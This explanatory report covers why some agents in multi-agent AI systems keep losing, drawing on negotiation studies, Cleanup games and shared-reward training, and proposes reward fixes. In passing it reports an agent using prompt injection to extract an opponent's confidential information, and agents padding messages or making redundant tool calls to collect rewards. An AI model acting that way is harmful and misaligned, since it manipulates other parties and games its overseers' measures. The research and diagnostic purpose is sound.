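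Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes both kinds of loss in another set of simulations. Buyers with weaker agents paid about 2% more than they would have with equally capable agents, which is a relative loss. In a separate case, a buyer hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone that normally cost $1,000, and the agent agreed to pay $900. If the phone was worth $500 to the buyer, the surplus is −$400. Measured against the normal price, the buyer saved $100.

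### Blaming the model or the instructions

A user whose agent does badly can get a better model or write better instructions. The evidence on which helps more is mixed.

Some participants in Project Deal asked for a friendly agent, and others told theirs to negotiate hard and start low. Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and mark which people had asked for aggressive bargaining. Sellers who had done so got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher. After adjusting for asking price, the difference was about $1 and not statistically significant. Asking for aggressive bargaining also had no statistically significant effect on the chance of selling or on the prices buyers paid.

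The data are too noisy to establish the company's conclusion that the model mattered much more than the instructions. Aggressive buyers paid an estimated $0.56 more than others, but the 95% interval runs from about $3.30 less to $4.50 more, so aggressive instructions could have saved buyers as much as the $2.45 that Opus did. Adjusting for the asking price may also remove some of the effect of the instructions, because that price is part of what a user tells the agent, although people with more valuable belongings would ask for more anyway.

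Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) gives better evidence because the researchers could repeat it. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and chatted with Claude for about five minutes about their reading tastes. Their agents then traded the books on an open floor. The researchers re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did.

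According to 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese report of a *Financial Times* story, agents told to be ruthless still did slightly better. Some of the more cooperative agents knowingly took books that ranked lower for their users so that every agent could get one. Those users probably still gained from the swap, since each had brought a book they wanted to give away, but a tougher agent might have got them a better one.

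Much of the shortfall in Project Swap came from agents misjudging their users' preferences, not from bargaining. Participants ranked ten books themselves, and Anthropic compared these rankings with the ones their agents had inferred from the chat. The two agreed on 61% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. An agent choosing between two of these books would pick the one its user liked less about 39% of the time. When an agent has the order wrong, negotiating better only makes it more likely to get the wrong book. These mistakes are also a reason to score the result by the user's own ranking, because the agent's ranking would count some of them as successes.

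In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), a paper from the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, people wrote instructions for agents that bought and sold on their behalf, and each agent traded with different counterparts. Results depended on who had written the instructions at least as much as on the information or code that the agents shared. The writer's gender and personality helped to predict the outcome, even though the agents had no access to either. The paper calls the ability to get an agent to pursue one's goals "machine fluency", and people with less of it did worse than other users.

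The paper also compares the agents with people who bargained in person in the same setting. Outcomes varied at least as much between agents as between people. This comparison is about the spread of outcomes, so it doesn't show that people with low machine fluency would have done better bargaining for themselves.

The two sets of findings may differ because the agents were instructed differently. In Project Deal, Claude interviewed everyone in the same way, and the analysis covered only whether people wanted an aggressive agent. People who write their own instructions can also differ in what they let the agent reveal, when they want it to walk away from a deal, and how clearly they explain these instructions.

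The other side's tactics matter as well. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) held a competition to design prompts for negotiating agents and ran more than 180,000 negotiations between the agents. In one negotiation that 凤凰网 describes, an agent tried to make its opponent reveal confidential information by prompt injection, hiding commands for a model in ordinary text. A user whose agent falls for this may do badly even with sensible instructions.

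### Why asking users doesn't detect the loss

After the trading in Project Deal, Anthropic asked participants to rate how fair each deal was, from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). The average was 4.05 for deals by Opus agents and 4.06 for deals by Haiku agents. Participants also ranked the four sets of purchases and sales their agents had made, without knowing which model had produced each set. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result.

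One reason is that buyers see only the price their own agent got, not what another agent would have got. Someone who values a lamp at $15 and pays $12 sees a $3 gain. If Opus would have paid $9.55, the buyer can't tell that from the deal. The buyer reasonably judges the deal fair because they did gain from it.

The ranking question let people compare results, but the results differed in more than price. If the Haiku agent happened to find a board game its user really wanted, the user might reasonably prefer that result despite overpaying by a few dollars. Rankings therefore measure how much people like the whole outcome, which reflects their welfare better than price alone but is a poor way to detect bad bargaining.

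If one end of the fairness scale means "unfair to the buyer" and the other "unfair to the seller", complaints from Haiku's buyers and sellers would move the average in opposite directions and could cancel out.

The survey was too small to show that users can't tell the difference. At least 20 of the 28 people would have had to prefer the same model for the result to be statistically significant. If 61% of all users preferred Opus, as 17 of these 28 did, a survey of this size would detect that preference only about one time in six. Satisfaction with individual deals was 0.22 points higher for Opus on a seven-point scale, with an interval from about −0.3 to +0.7, so a modest difference in satisfaction is also possible.

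Testers should therefore rely on the valuations users gave before the agents started. They can use these valuations and the recorded prices to calculate each surplus, and rerun the same negotiation with another model to see what it would have achieved. A satisfaction survey afterwards can cover what the prices leave out, such as an unwanted second snowboard.

### Putting a strong model in the losing seat

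To find out whether a weak model is causing a loss, the tester can put a stronger model in the same seat without changing the task, the instructions, the other agents or anything else. If the loss disappears, the weaker model was the cause, but if it remains, the seat is the more likely cause. This takes fewer runs than a full rotation of models through seats because only one seat changes.

The tournament that Bergemann and colleagues ran contains several such comparisons. In each row here, the opponent is o3:

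| Seat and outcome | With the weaker model | With o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller: sold below its minimum | 11.5% (GPT-4.1) | 0.0% |
| Seller: sold below its minimum | 9.5% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 0.0% |
| Buyer: share of the surplus | 11.6% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 32.3% |

The sellers' losses disappear when o3 replaces the weaker models, so the weaker models were the cause. The buyer's low share comes partly from its model and partly from its role. Replacing Flash with o3 nearly triples the buyer's share, but the buyer still gets less than a third of the surplus against an identical model. This remaining disadvantage comes from the buyer's role, since the seller names the first price. Its size depends on how the models bargain. When DeepSeek-V3 bargained with itself, the buyer got 48.5%, so the role made almost no difference.

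The replacement model has to be strong in the role being tested. DeepSeek-V3 ranked third of the five models as a buyer and last as a seller. A tester who chose it for its results as a buyer and then used it as a seller might wrongly conclude that the role, not the model, caused the poor result.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua et al., 2025) found a disadvantage that a stronger model might not remove. In its simulated market, customers' agents search for businesses, exchange messages with the businesses' agents, receive proposals and pay. Every model tested strongly favoured the first proposal it received, which made a fast response 10 to 30 times as advantageous as a better offer. With ideal search results, the best models came close to the highest possible total benefit, but results got much worse as the market grew.

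Businesses that answer late with a good offer lose out to faster competitors, and customers who miss that offer do worse than they would have with the best one available. Both may still do better than they would without the market. A late business could switch to a stronger model and write a better proposal, but this would help little unless the model also answered sooner, and a model that reasons for longer might answer later. The cause is in the customer's agent, so replacing the business's model would not fix the problem.

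#### Measuring the baseline again

A stronger model may also do better alone, so the tester has to repeat any solo runs with the new model. Suppose agent C in the running example uses a small model and earns 2 points in the group and 3 alone. With a larger model, it earns 5 in the group and 6 alone. Its group payoff has more than doubled, but its surplus is still −1, which a tester who looked only at the payoff would miss.

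This isn't necessary when the baseline is a user's limit price, because an item is worth the same to the user whichever model bargains.

The comparison also needs enough episodes with each model. If results vary mainly from task to task, using the same tasks for both models, as Bergemann and colleagues did with their listings, reduces the number of episodes needed.

#### Checking the other agents

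Upgrading one agent can make another lose. In a price negotiation, whatever the upgraded buyer saves comes out of the seller's payoff. The seller may still profit, as when the price falls from $12 to $9.55 and the seller's minimum is $8. But GPT-4.1 sold below its minimum only when o3 was the buyer, so switching the buyer to o3 could turn a seller's small gain, or no deal, into a loss. After changing one model, the tester should recalculate every agent's surplus. If the original loser still loses with the stronger model, the tester should next examine the rules for its role and the rewards.

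## What a chronic loser shows about the reward design

If a role still loses on average after a stronger model takes it over, the cause probably lies in the rules or the rewards. Several faults can produce the same negative surplus, but they work in different ways, so a tester can usually tell them apart by changing one rule and rerunning the episodes.

### A private cost with a shared benefit

*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018) introduced Cleanup, the river-and-apples game from the study by Wei and colleagues discussed earlier. Waste builds up in the river, and apples grow more slowly as it gets dirtier. Agents earn a point for each apple but nothing for cleaning. In the version that *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) uses, they also lose a point each time they fire the cleaning beam.

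Here is a simplified version with three agents:

| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody cleans | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| C cleans | 10 | 10 | 1 | 21 |
| Surplus | +7 | +7 | −2 | +12 |

The total more than doubles, but C loses 2 points. If C learns from its own reward, it will stop cleaning, because it earns 3 points from harvesting and only 1 from cleaning. The river then fills with waste and all three agents return to 3 points. Everyone could gain from the 21 points if the agents took turns cleaning, since they would average 7 each. The fault in the reward design is that only C loses points by cleaning, while A and B get all of the benefit.

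The visible sign is that when the loser stops helping, its own payoff rises and everyone else's falls. A tester can check for this by telling C to harvest in some episodes and comparing all three agents' payoffs with those from the other episodes. A fuller test is a Schelling diagram, which plots the payoffs for cooperating and for defecting against the number of other agents who cooperate. If the line for defecting is higher throughout, an agent earns more by not helping, however many others help.

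Language-model agents can learn to stop cleaning without retraining. In *OpenSocialJax* (2026), frontier models played a version of Cleanup over successive trials. They cleaned actively at first, then left the work to fewer and fewer agents. One agent wrote in its notes, "I can rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting." Each agent saw only its own apple rewards, so it could easily credit a good result to its harvesting and overlook the cleaning behind it. If the total amount of cleaning stays level while fewer agents clean, the agents have specialised, but if it falls, they are free-riding.

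The cleaner doesn't always stop. In Wei and colleagues' runs with individual rewards, one agent kept cleaning to the end. Judging from their averages, it picked roughly 20 apples per episode and its partner roughly 100. Apples in their game stop growing above a certain level of pollution, so a cleaner that quit would probably get almost nothing. Similarly, if A, B and C earned 0 without cleaning instead of 3, C's single point would be a gain, so C would have a reason to continue.

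In a team of language models, the private cost of contributing is usually tokens. Liang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Everyone Contributes!*, model such a team as a public goods game in which each agent pays for its own tokens and receives an equal share of a reward for the final result. Suppose one of four agents can do an extra check that costs it 1 point and adds 2 points to the team's reward. Its share of the added reward is 0.5, so it loses 0.5 overall, while the other three gain 0.5 each. Liang and colleagues prove that every agent will contribute under certain conditions, one of which is that an agent's share of each additional point of quality exceeds its cost of producing that point. A tester can make the same comparison with measured costs.

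### Credit only for finishing

Suppose agent A finds a bug, agent B repairs it and agent C submits the repair, and the system gives 12 points to whoever submits it. If each agent loses 2 points for the tokens it uses, the net rewards are −2, −2 and +10. A and B would lose points in every episode even if they did most of the work.

With this fault, the loss depends on who takes the last step. To check for this, the tester can rotate that step among the agents without changing the rest of their work. If the surplus moves with the step, the payment rule is probably the cause.

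A second test is to remove an agent and measure how the score changes. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) does this with a Thinker, which writes out some reasoning, and a Solver, which uses it to answer a mathematics question. The Thinker's contribution is the pair's score minus the Solver's score when it answers alone. In some pairings the Solver did better alone, so the Thinker's contribution was negative. The Solver can't be tested this way, because without it there is no final answer. A tester could instead replace the Solver with a standard model and measure its contribution relative to that model.

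Removing one agent at a time can also miss contributions that overlap. If two reviewers notice the same serious bug, removing either one changes nothing, but removing both lets the bug through. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) makes the general point that an agent's contribution depends on which other agents are present, and that the Shapley value is one way to average over the possible groups. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) proposes valuing a single message by returning to the point in the run where the agent sent it, substituting different messages, and running the team again from there. Comparing the results shows how much the original message helped.

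### Shared rewards and hidden work

*LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) introduces MAGRPO, a method for training a team of language models on a shared reward. Each model writes a group of responses to its own prompt. The trainer combines these into joint answers, scores each one and subtracts the group's average score. It then uses the same difference to update every model. If a joint answer scores 8 and the average is 5, every model's update has a weight of +3, even if one of the models contributed nothing.

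Because the agents always receive the same reward, the Gini coefficient of their rewards is 0 whenever it is defined. To tell whether one agent is doing the others' share of the work, the tester has to measure each agent's effort (such as tokens or time used) and contribution (how much worse the result would be without that agent's work).

In one of Liu and colleagues' tests, a helper model wrote an auxiliary Python function and a main model wrote the function that could call it, without exchanging messages. On problems that suit this division of work, training raised the share of tests passed from 40.1% to 71.2%. But in some solutions the helper's function handled the core logic, and the main model only added a backup or decoration. The main model usually took these roles when few of the training problems called for cooperation. A backup can still be valuable if the helper's function sometimes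 fails. A tester can check whether the backup helps by replacing each function in turn with a trivial one and rerunning the tests.

Liu and colleagues argue that a joint reward lets agents specialise, while individual rewards need careful design for each role and can bring agents into conflict. This argument is good when all the agents work for one user, but weaker when different users pay for their agents' tokens, because a shared reward doesn't compensate the user whose agent does most of the work.

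Wei and colleagues' Cleanup results show how large the hidden difference can be. When rewards were shared instead of individual, the cleaner's time spent cleaning rose from 18% to about 28%, and the number of apples it picked fell from 20 to about 5.

A shared reward can even make the best contributor the loser. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (He, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which three agents look for four contradictions in a set of documents. Each distinct correct claim adds 0.25 to the group's score, and each wrong one subtracts 0.0625. The third column below shows what each agent's claims would score on their own.

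| Agent | Claims | Own score | Shared reward | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 correct | 0.500 | 0.250 | −0.250 |
| 2 | 1 correct (also found by agent 1), 1 wrong | 0.188 | 0.250 | +0.063 |
| 3 | 3 wrong | −0.188 | 0.250 | +0.438 |

If the baseline is each agent's own score, agent 1 loses by cooperating and agent 3, which found nothing, gains the most. Without agent 3's claims, the group would score 0.438 instead of 0.250. The Shapley values for agents 1, 2 and 3 are 0.375, 0.063 and −0.188, which reflects that agent 1 did most of the useful work and agent 3 did harm.

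#### Agents that stop contributing

*Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* describes an agent that stops contributing during training. A planning agent sets intermediate goals, a reasoning agent carries them out, and only the final answer earns a reward. The researchers estimated an agent's influence by hiding one of its messages and measuring how much the model's predictions for the next message changed. The reasoning agent's influence rose slightly at first, then fell almost to zero. It often left its turn blank or summarised what the planning agent had written.

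The team's average score over seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 50.2% to 52.0% with training. A tester who looked only at this score would have seen an improvement and missed that one member was dropping out. An agent trained alone reached 55.1%.

The shared reward was only part of the cause of the laziness. The training formula also divided each run's update by its number of turns. If a two-turn run and a four-turn run both succeed, each turn gets a weight of 1/2 in the first and 1/4 in the second, so training reinforces the shorter run more strongly. Runs with a lazy agent tended to be shorter. By the same math, a short run that fails should get a larger penalty per turn, although the paper claims a smaller one. The division therefore encourages laziness only if short runs succeed often enough. Removing the division reduced the laziness but did not eliminate it, so a tester should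 check the training formula before blaming the reward alone.

A team doesn't necessarily lose much accuracy when its reward hides each agent's contribution. Li and colleagues compared a shared reward with one based on the Thinker's measured contribution. In their main comparison, the contribution-based reward raised accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points for all four models, but on other benchmarks it raised accuracy in some cases and lowered it in others.

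Effort is easier to measure than contribution, but it can mislead. A survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), describes agents that pad their messages or make redundant tool calls when they are rewarded for messages or calls. An agent with a high token count may thus be adding very little. The survey also warns that one final reward carries less information about each decision as runs get longer. Most academic methods train on runs of up to about a hundred decisions, while the developer of Kimi K2.6 reports runs of about 4,000 steps. Tests of contribution should therefore use runs as long as those in the real system.

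### Individual rewards on different scales

When agents' rewards have different ranges, normalizing them together can stop an agent from learning. Many training methods normalize by subtracting an average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation, so that better-than-average attempts get positive updates.

Suppose a coder earns 9 and 11 points in two attempts, and a reviewer earns 1 and 3. The pooled average is 6 and the standard deviation is 4.1.

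| | Coder, worse attempt | Coder, better attempt | Reviewer, worse attempt | Reviewer, better attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 9 | 11 | 1 | 3 |
| Update weight, pooled | +0.73 | +1.21 | −1.21 | −0.73 |
| Update weight, each agent separately | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |

When the agents' rewards are pooled for normalisation, training discourages even the reviewer's better attempt and encourages even the coder's worse one. The reviewer may then fail to improve, and its payoff may stay below its baseline. An agent with this problem receives negative updates almost every time, even for its best attempts. Normalising each agent's rewards separately and training again would test whether pooling is the cause.

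*Dr. MAS* (2026) compared the two methods on teams of language models. With pooled normalisation, training was unstable and improvement was slow. Using each agent's own average and standard deviation gave the most stable training and the best final performance. This comparison measured team performance, so it doesn't show whether pooling made any particular agent lose.

A difference in scale alone can't make a surplus negative, so if the agent's surplus was already negative before training, the tester should look for another cause.

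### Penalties that fall on the wrong agent

The reward that Liang and colleagues propose penalizes every agent when the team fails. This gives all the agents an incentive to help the team succeed, but it also punishes agents that did their work correctly. Suppose the penalty is 5 points and the last agent causes one task in five to fail. Each agent then loses an average of 1 point per task to penalties, so an agent that would otherwise gain an average of 0.5 points per task loses 0.5 instead, even if its own work is always correct.

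This fault causes losses mainly in episodes where another agent made a mistake. The tester can record which action triggered each penalty, assign the penalty to the agent responsible and recalculate every agent's surplus. If the loser's surplus becomes positive, the penalty rule explains the loss.

Cleanup shows why penalties should be recorded separately from other rewards. Agents can fire a beam that deducts 1 point from the shooter and 50 from the target, so one hit cancels the value of 50 apples. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, untrained agents fired it often and had negative returns until they learned not to. A tester who saw only the totals might have blamed the losses on cleaning.

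A reward can also have the opposite fault and penalize an agent too little for its mistakes. He et al. trained small language models to find contradictions in documents and scored them with F1, which combines the share of contradictions found with the share of claims that are correct. Adding a claim raises the expected F1 if its chance of being correct is more than half the current F1. If the group's F1 is 10% and one agent's own F1 is 4%, a claim with a 3% chance of being correct raises the agent's expected score but lowers the group's.

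Training each agent on its own success more than doubled the F1 of an agent tested alone, but it lowered the F1 of groups of four from 10.5% to 7.7% and the share of their claims that were correct from 33.3% to 12.2%. These errors harm whoever relies on the group's list. If agents improve alone while their group gets worse, the tester should check whether the individual rewards leave out harm to others.

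### Unequal starting resources or valuations

Rules that treat every agent alike can still produce a regular loser if the agents start from different positions. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) placed two learning agents near the waste in Cleanup and two near the orchard. When training maximised the group's return, one agent near the waste did most of the cleaning and one near the orchard took most of the apples. If swapping the starting places moves the loss to another agent, the starting place is the cause.

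Differences in what agents want can have a less obvious effect. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* tested this with Gemini Pro agents. In its Kelly game, agents bid for a resource, pay their bids and receive shares in proportion to them. If every agent halves its bid, each pays half as much for the same share. In its Cournot game, each agent chooses a quantity and pays a price per unit equal to the sum of all the agents' quantities.

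When two agents in the Cournot game each valued a unit at 15, they started at the selfish equilibrium of 5 units each, earning 25 points each. By the fifth round both had cut back to 3.75 units, the best joint outcome, and earned 28.1 points each. The agent that cut back first temporarily earned only 24 points while the other earned 30.

The researchers then varied the gap between the agents' valuations. When the gap was small, the agents still restrained themselves and chose similar quantities. When it was large, they played close to their selfish best responses. The change was abrupt. The paper explains it with a tolerance threshold, where an agent keeps matching the other's quantity until doing so lowers its own payoff too much, then stops altogether. The paper doesn't report how large the gap was when this happened.

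The payoffs of the Cournot game suggest why large gaps are a problem. The table compares the selfish equilibrium with the outcome when both agents choose the same quantity to maximise their combined payoff.

| Value of a unit to each agent | Payoffs at the selfish equilibrium | Payoffs with equal quantities |
|---|---|---|
| 15 and 15 | 25.0 and 25.0 | 28.1 and 28.1 |
| 15 and 14.5 | 26.7 and 21.8 | 28.1 and 26.3 |
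| 15 and 9 | 49.0 and 1.0 | 27.0 and 9.0 |

With valuations of 15 and 14.5, both agents gain from restraint. With 15 and 9, the first agent would lose 22 points. It loses from this arrangement whenever the gap between the valuations is more than about 0.9, so its return to selfish play fits the participation constraint. Maximising the total instead would give the first agent 56.25 points and the second nothing. The second agent would then be the loser, and would gain only if the first compensated it. Smaller cutbacks could help both without compensation. Reducing their choices from the selfish equilibrium of 7 and 1 units to 6.5 and 0.6 would earn them about 51.4 and 1.1 points.

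The agents' restraint may come partly from their instructions. The prompt for the Kelly game explained the benefits of lower bids and recommended matching an opponent who bid low. The agents also couldn't see each other's valuations and tended to assume they were the same as their own, which may be why small gaps made little difference.

Because behaviour can change abruptly as valuations diverge, a tester should try several gaps, from zero to the largest expected in practice. A system that benefits everyone in a test with similar users may produce a chronic loser when users' needs differ more.

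### When the rewards are not at fault

Some users choose to take a financial loss, like those in Paliskara and colleagues' group-booking test who asked to pay more than an even share. The tester should check the instructions and valuations that the user gave before the episode. If the user gained by their own valuation, changing the rewards to remove the financial loss would go against what the user wanted.

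An agent may also lose because its model is weak, in which case a stronger model in the same seat should remove the loss.

The third possibility is that the baseline is wrong. Suppose the tester measured the 3-point baseline for Cleanup without cleaning in a short run that started with a clean river. In a full-length run, waste might build up until no apples grew, and the true baseline would be close to 0. C's 1 point would then be a small gain from cooperating, though the division would still be very uneven. The baseline run therefore has to last as long as the cooperative run and start from the same conditions.

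### A diagnostic table

Several causes can be present at once, so the tester should change one thing at a time and recalculate every agent's surplus after each change.

| Sign | Likely cause | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The loser's payoff rises when it stops helping, and the others' payoffs fall | Private cost, shared benefit | Have the loser stop helping in some episodes and compare all payoffs |
| The loss depends on who takes the last step | Credit only for finishing | Rotate the last step, and measure the result without the loser's work |
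| Rewards are equal, but effort or influence is not | Shared reward that hides who did the work | Remove each agent's work, separately and in combinations |
| One agent's updates are nearly always negative, even for its best attempts | Rewards on different scales | Normalise each agent's rewards separately and retrain |
| Losses are concentrated in episodes where another agent made a mistake | Penalty on the wrong agent | Charge each penalty to the agent that caused it and recalculate |
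| Agents improve alone, but the group gets worse | Individual rewards that leave out costs to others | Compare solo and group scores during training |
| The loss stays with a starting place, budget or valuation when models rotate | Unequal starting resources or valuations | Swap these between agents, and try several sizes of gap |
| The user's own valuation shows a gain | The user chose the sacrifice | Check the instructions given before the episode |
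| The loss disappears with a stronger model | Weak model | Replace only that model and measure any solo baseline again |
| The loss disappears when the baseline run matches real conditions | Wrong baseline | Repeat the baseline run with the same length, resources and starting conditions |

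## Changing the rewards so that every agent gains

Once a tester knows why an agent keeps losing, the developer can change what the agents receive, what they learn from, or who does the burdensome work. Side payments and contribution-based shares change the payoffs, so they suit language models that nobody plans to retrain. Floors and fairness terms change the training reward. Some remedies ensure that no agent loses, while others only bring the payoffs closer together.

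| Remedy | Does every agent gain or break even? | Are the payoffs more even? |
|---|---|---|
| Floor at each agent's baseline | Yes, on average, if the agents can meet every floor and training succeeds | Not necessarily |
| Side payments under a voluntary contract | Yes, if the agents judge their own interests correctly | Only if the terms make them so |
| Shares based on contribution | Yes, if each agent adds at least its solo earnings to any group it joins | Only as far as contributions are |
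| Fairness term in the training reward | Not guaranteed | Usually |
| Rotating the costly role | Yes, if the average over all roles is at or above the baseline | Yes, over a full rotation of equally able agents |

The experiments on contribution-based shares used language models. Those on inequality limits and fairness terms used small neural networks that learned one environment from scratch, so their results may not carry over to language models.

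### A floor under each agent

A developer who wants mutual benefit can aim for exactly that: the highest total at which each agent's average payoff reaches its baseline. Training can enforce this condition with a penalty weight for each agent:

1. Set every weight to zero.
2. Train all the agents on the group's total plus, for each agent, its weight times its surplus.
3. After each batch of episodes, update each weight: new weight = max(0, old weight + step size × (baseline − average payoff)).
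4. Repeat until the average payoffs settle.

An agent's weight rises while its reward is below its floor and falls while its reward is above it. Suppose the three agents in the running example can learn either division X (16, 12 and 2) or a more generous plan that gives them 13, 10 and 5, for a total of 28. Agent C's floor is its baseline of 3. If C's weight is *w*, X scores 30 − *w* and the generous plan scores 28 + 2*w*, so the generous plan scores higher once *w* is above 2/3.

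With a step size of 0.1, C's shortfall of 1 point raises *w* to 0.7 after seven batches, and the agents switch to the generous plan. C is then 2 points above its floor, so *w* drops to 0.5 and X wins the next two batches. From then on the agents use the generous plan in one batch out of three. C averages exactly 3 points, and the total averages 29.3. (Real learners change more gradually, but their weights can oscillate in a similar way.)

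The floor holds on average, not in every episode. It doesn't even out the rewards, since A still averages 15 points, and C gains nothing over working alone. If the tester's estimate of the baseline could be half a point too low, the developer should set the floor at 3.5 or higher. If a weight keeps rising, either the floors add up to more than the group can earn or training hasn't found a way to meet them.

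*Beyond Scalar Welfare* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of rising weight to limit inequality instead. Its Equity-Lagrangian method sets a band around the average payoff and measures how far each agent falls outside it, above or below. It then computes how much of this excess would have to move between agents for all of them to have the same amount. The penalty weight rises while that figure exceeds a chosen limit.

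This measure includes no baseline and can't distinguish X from Y. With a band of 20% around the average of 10, the excesses are 4, 0 and 6 under X and 6, 0 and 4 under Y. The measure is also always zero for two agents, even when one takes everything, because both are equally far from their average.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the method on four agents that share one server, adding it to existing training methods. Here are three of them, before and after:

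| Training method | Server use | Worst-off agent's share | Best-off agent's share | Inequality measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMA | 0.98 → 0.95 | 0.00 → 0.03 | 0.83 → 0.61 | 17.6 → 10.5 |
| FEN | 0.93 → 0.94 | 0.03 → 0.05 | 0.62 → 0.52 | 10.9 → 7.4 |
| WQMIX | 0.35 → 0.78 | 0.06 → 0.03 | 0.11 → 0.51 | 0.05 → 9.1 |

Inequality fell by 40% with COMA and 32% with FEN, and server use barely dropped. But the worst-off agent still got 5% of the server's time or less, when an equal share would be about 25%. WQMIX had divided the server's time evenly only because it left the server mostly idle. After the change, the server was much busier, but the worst-off agent got less than before. Limiting inequality therefore doesn't guarantee any agent a minimum. A floor of even 0.1 would have guaranteed one, if training could meet it.

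### Side payments and contracts

In the simplified Cleanup game, C cleans the river while A and B harvest. A and B get 10 points each and C gets 1, against a baseline of 3 each. If each harvester gives C 3 points, all three end up with 7, so everyone gains equally over the baseline and the total stays at 21. Other transfers would also leave nobody below the baseline, as long as C receives at least 2 points in total and neither harvester gives up more than 7.

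The contract needs two conditions. First, the payment has to depend on C cleaning, or C could take the 6 points and harvest instead. Second, the contract should take effect only if everybody signs. If A refuses and B still pays its 3 points, C has 4 points, which is better than the 3 it would get otherwise, so it keeps cleaning and A keeps all 10 points. B can reason the same way, and if both refuse, C stops cleaning. When the contract requires every signature, A gets 7 points if it signs and 3 if it refuses.

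In *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (2022), Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell apply contracts to learning agents. The agents exchange rewards according to whether their actions count as cooperative or defective under a predefined contract, as Demir, Aydın and colleagues explain in *Fairness over Equality* (2026). Language models can use contracts too, and in CoopEval contracts gave the highest average score of any mechanism.

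A contract can restore the full total and still divide it very unevenly. Suppose A writes the contract and the others can only accept or refuse. A can ask B for almost 7 points and pay C just over 2, which leaves B and C with slightly above 3 each and A with almost 15. All three gain by signing, so the contract is mutually beneficial. But the rewards are more unequal than when C cleaned for nothing, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.38 instead of 0.29. Whoever writes the terms gets most of the surplus, so a developer who also wants an even split should fix the terms in advance or let a neutral program set them.

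Voluntary signing protects an agent only if the agent knows what it would get without the contract. GPT-4.1 sometimes sold to o3 below its own minimum price, so it might also sign a bad contract. As a simple safeguard, the system could compute each signer's expected surplus before the contract takes effect and reject the contract if any signer's surplus is negative.

### Shares based on contribution

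The Shapley value sets each agent's share by what it adds to the group. To compute it for the running example, we need to know what every subgroup earns. Suppose that A and B earn 18 together and that C earns 12 with either of them. The solo earnings are 6, 6 and 3, and all three together earn 30. The agents can join the group in six orders, and each row shows how much the earnings rise when each agent joins:

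| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 6 | 12 | 12 |
| A, C, B | 6 | 18 | 6 |
| B, A, C | 12 | 6 | 12 |
| B, C, A | 18 | 6 | 6 |
| C, A, B | 9 | 18 | 3 |
| C, B, A | 18 | 9 | 3 |
| Average | 11.5 | 11.5 | 7 |

The Shapley division is 11.5, 11.5 and 7, so the surpluses are +5.5, +5.5 and +4. Splitting the 15-point surplus equally would give 11, 11 and 8. C gets one point less under the Shapley division because A and B gain 6 points by working together, whereas C and either of them gain only 3 together.

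Both divisions benefit everyone here, but the Shapley value doesn't always do so. If C added only 1 point to A or B alone and 2 points to the pair, its Shapley value would be (3 + 3 + 1 + 1 + 2 + 2) ÷ 6 = 2, one point less than it earns by itself. The three agents would then earn only 30 together, compared with 31 if A and B earned 28 as a pair and C earned 3 by itself, so the better remedy is to let C work alone.

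The main practical problem is the number of runs. Ten agents form 1,023 subgroups, so running 56 episodes for each would take about 57,000 episodes. A tester can instead draw 200 random orders of the agents, add the agents one at a time in each order, and run one episode after each addition, which takes 2,000 episodes. This only estimates each agent's contribution, so agents with slightly different estimates may have contributed equally.

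#### Shapley-Coop

In *Shapley-Coop* (Hua, Chen and colleagues, 2025), language models estimate contributions and negotiate payments themselves. Before acting, each agent considers how much the group could earn and whether its planned action would help or harm the others. It then asks for a payment or offers one. After the task, each agent estimates how much less the group would have earned without it, proposes a division and negotiates until the group agrees. This avoids having to run the task with different subgroups of agents, but the shares depend on the models' judgement.

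The formula printed for this last stage isn't quite the Shapley value. It averages over all subgroups but uses the same number for each, the amount the agent adds to the full group. In the running example, that gives 18, 18 and 12, which add up to 48, although there are only 30 points to share. Scaling them down to total 30 gives 11.25, 11.25 and 7.5, which is close to the true Shapley values here but won't be in every case.

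In the first test, Escape Room, one agent can lose 1 point by pulling a lever so that the other can leave through a door and gain 10. The Shapley division gives each 4.5, so the agent that leaves should pay the other 5.5. Any payment between 1 and 10 would leave both no worse off than doing nothing. Two copies of DeepSeek-V3 consistently failed without negotiation and occasionally succeeded with ordinary negotiation. Reasoning about payments before acting led them to cooperate, but the agent that first reached an agreement could end up with much more than its share. The full method produced payoffs close to the Shapley division.

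In the second test, Raid Battle, four heroes have ten turns to defeat a boss. A hero earns 2 points for attacking but only 0.5 for healing a teammate or for taunting, which draws the boss's next attack onto the hero. With ordinary negotiation, the heroes neglected taunting. Judging by the published damage figures, which appear to cover three runs at each of three levels, the heroes did enough damage to win in eight of nine runs with Shapley-Coop and in none with ordinary negotiation. At the easiest level, total taunts over the three runs rose from 1 with ordinary negotiation to 17 with Shapley-Coop.

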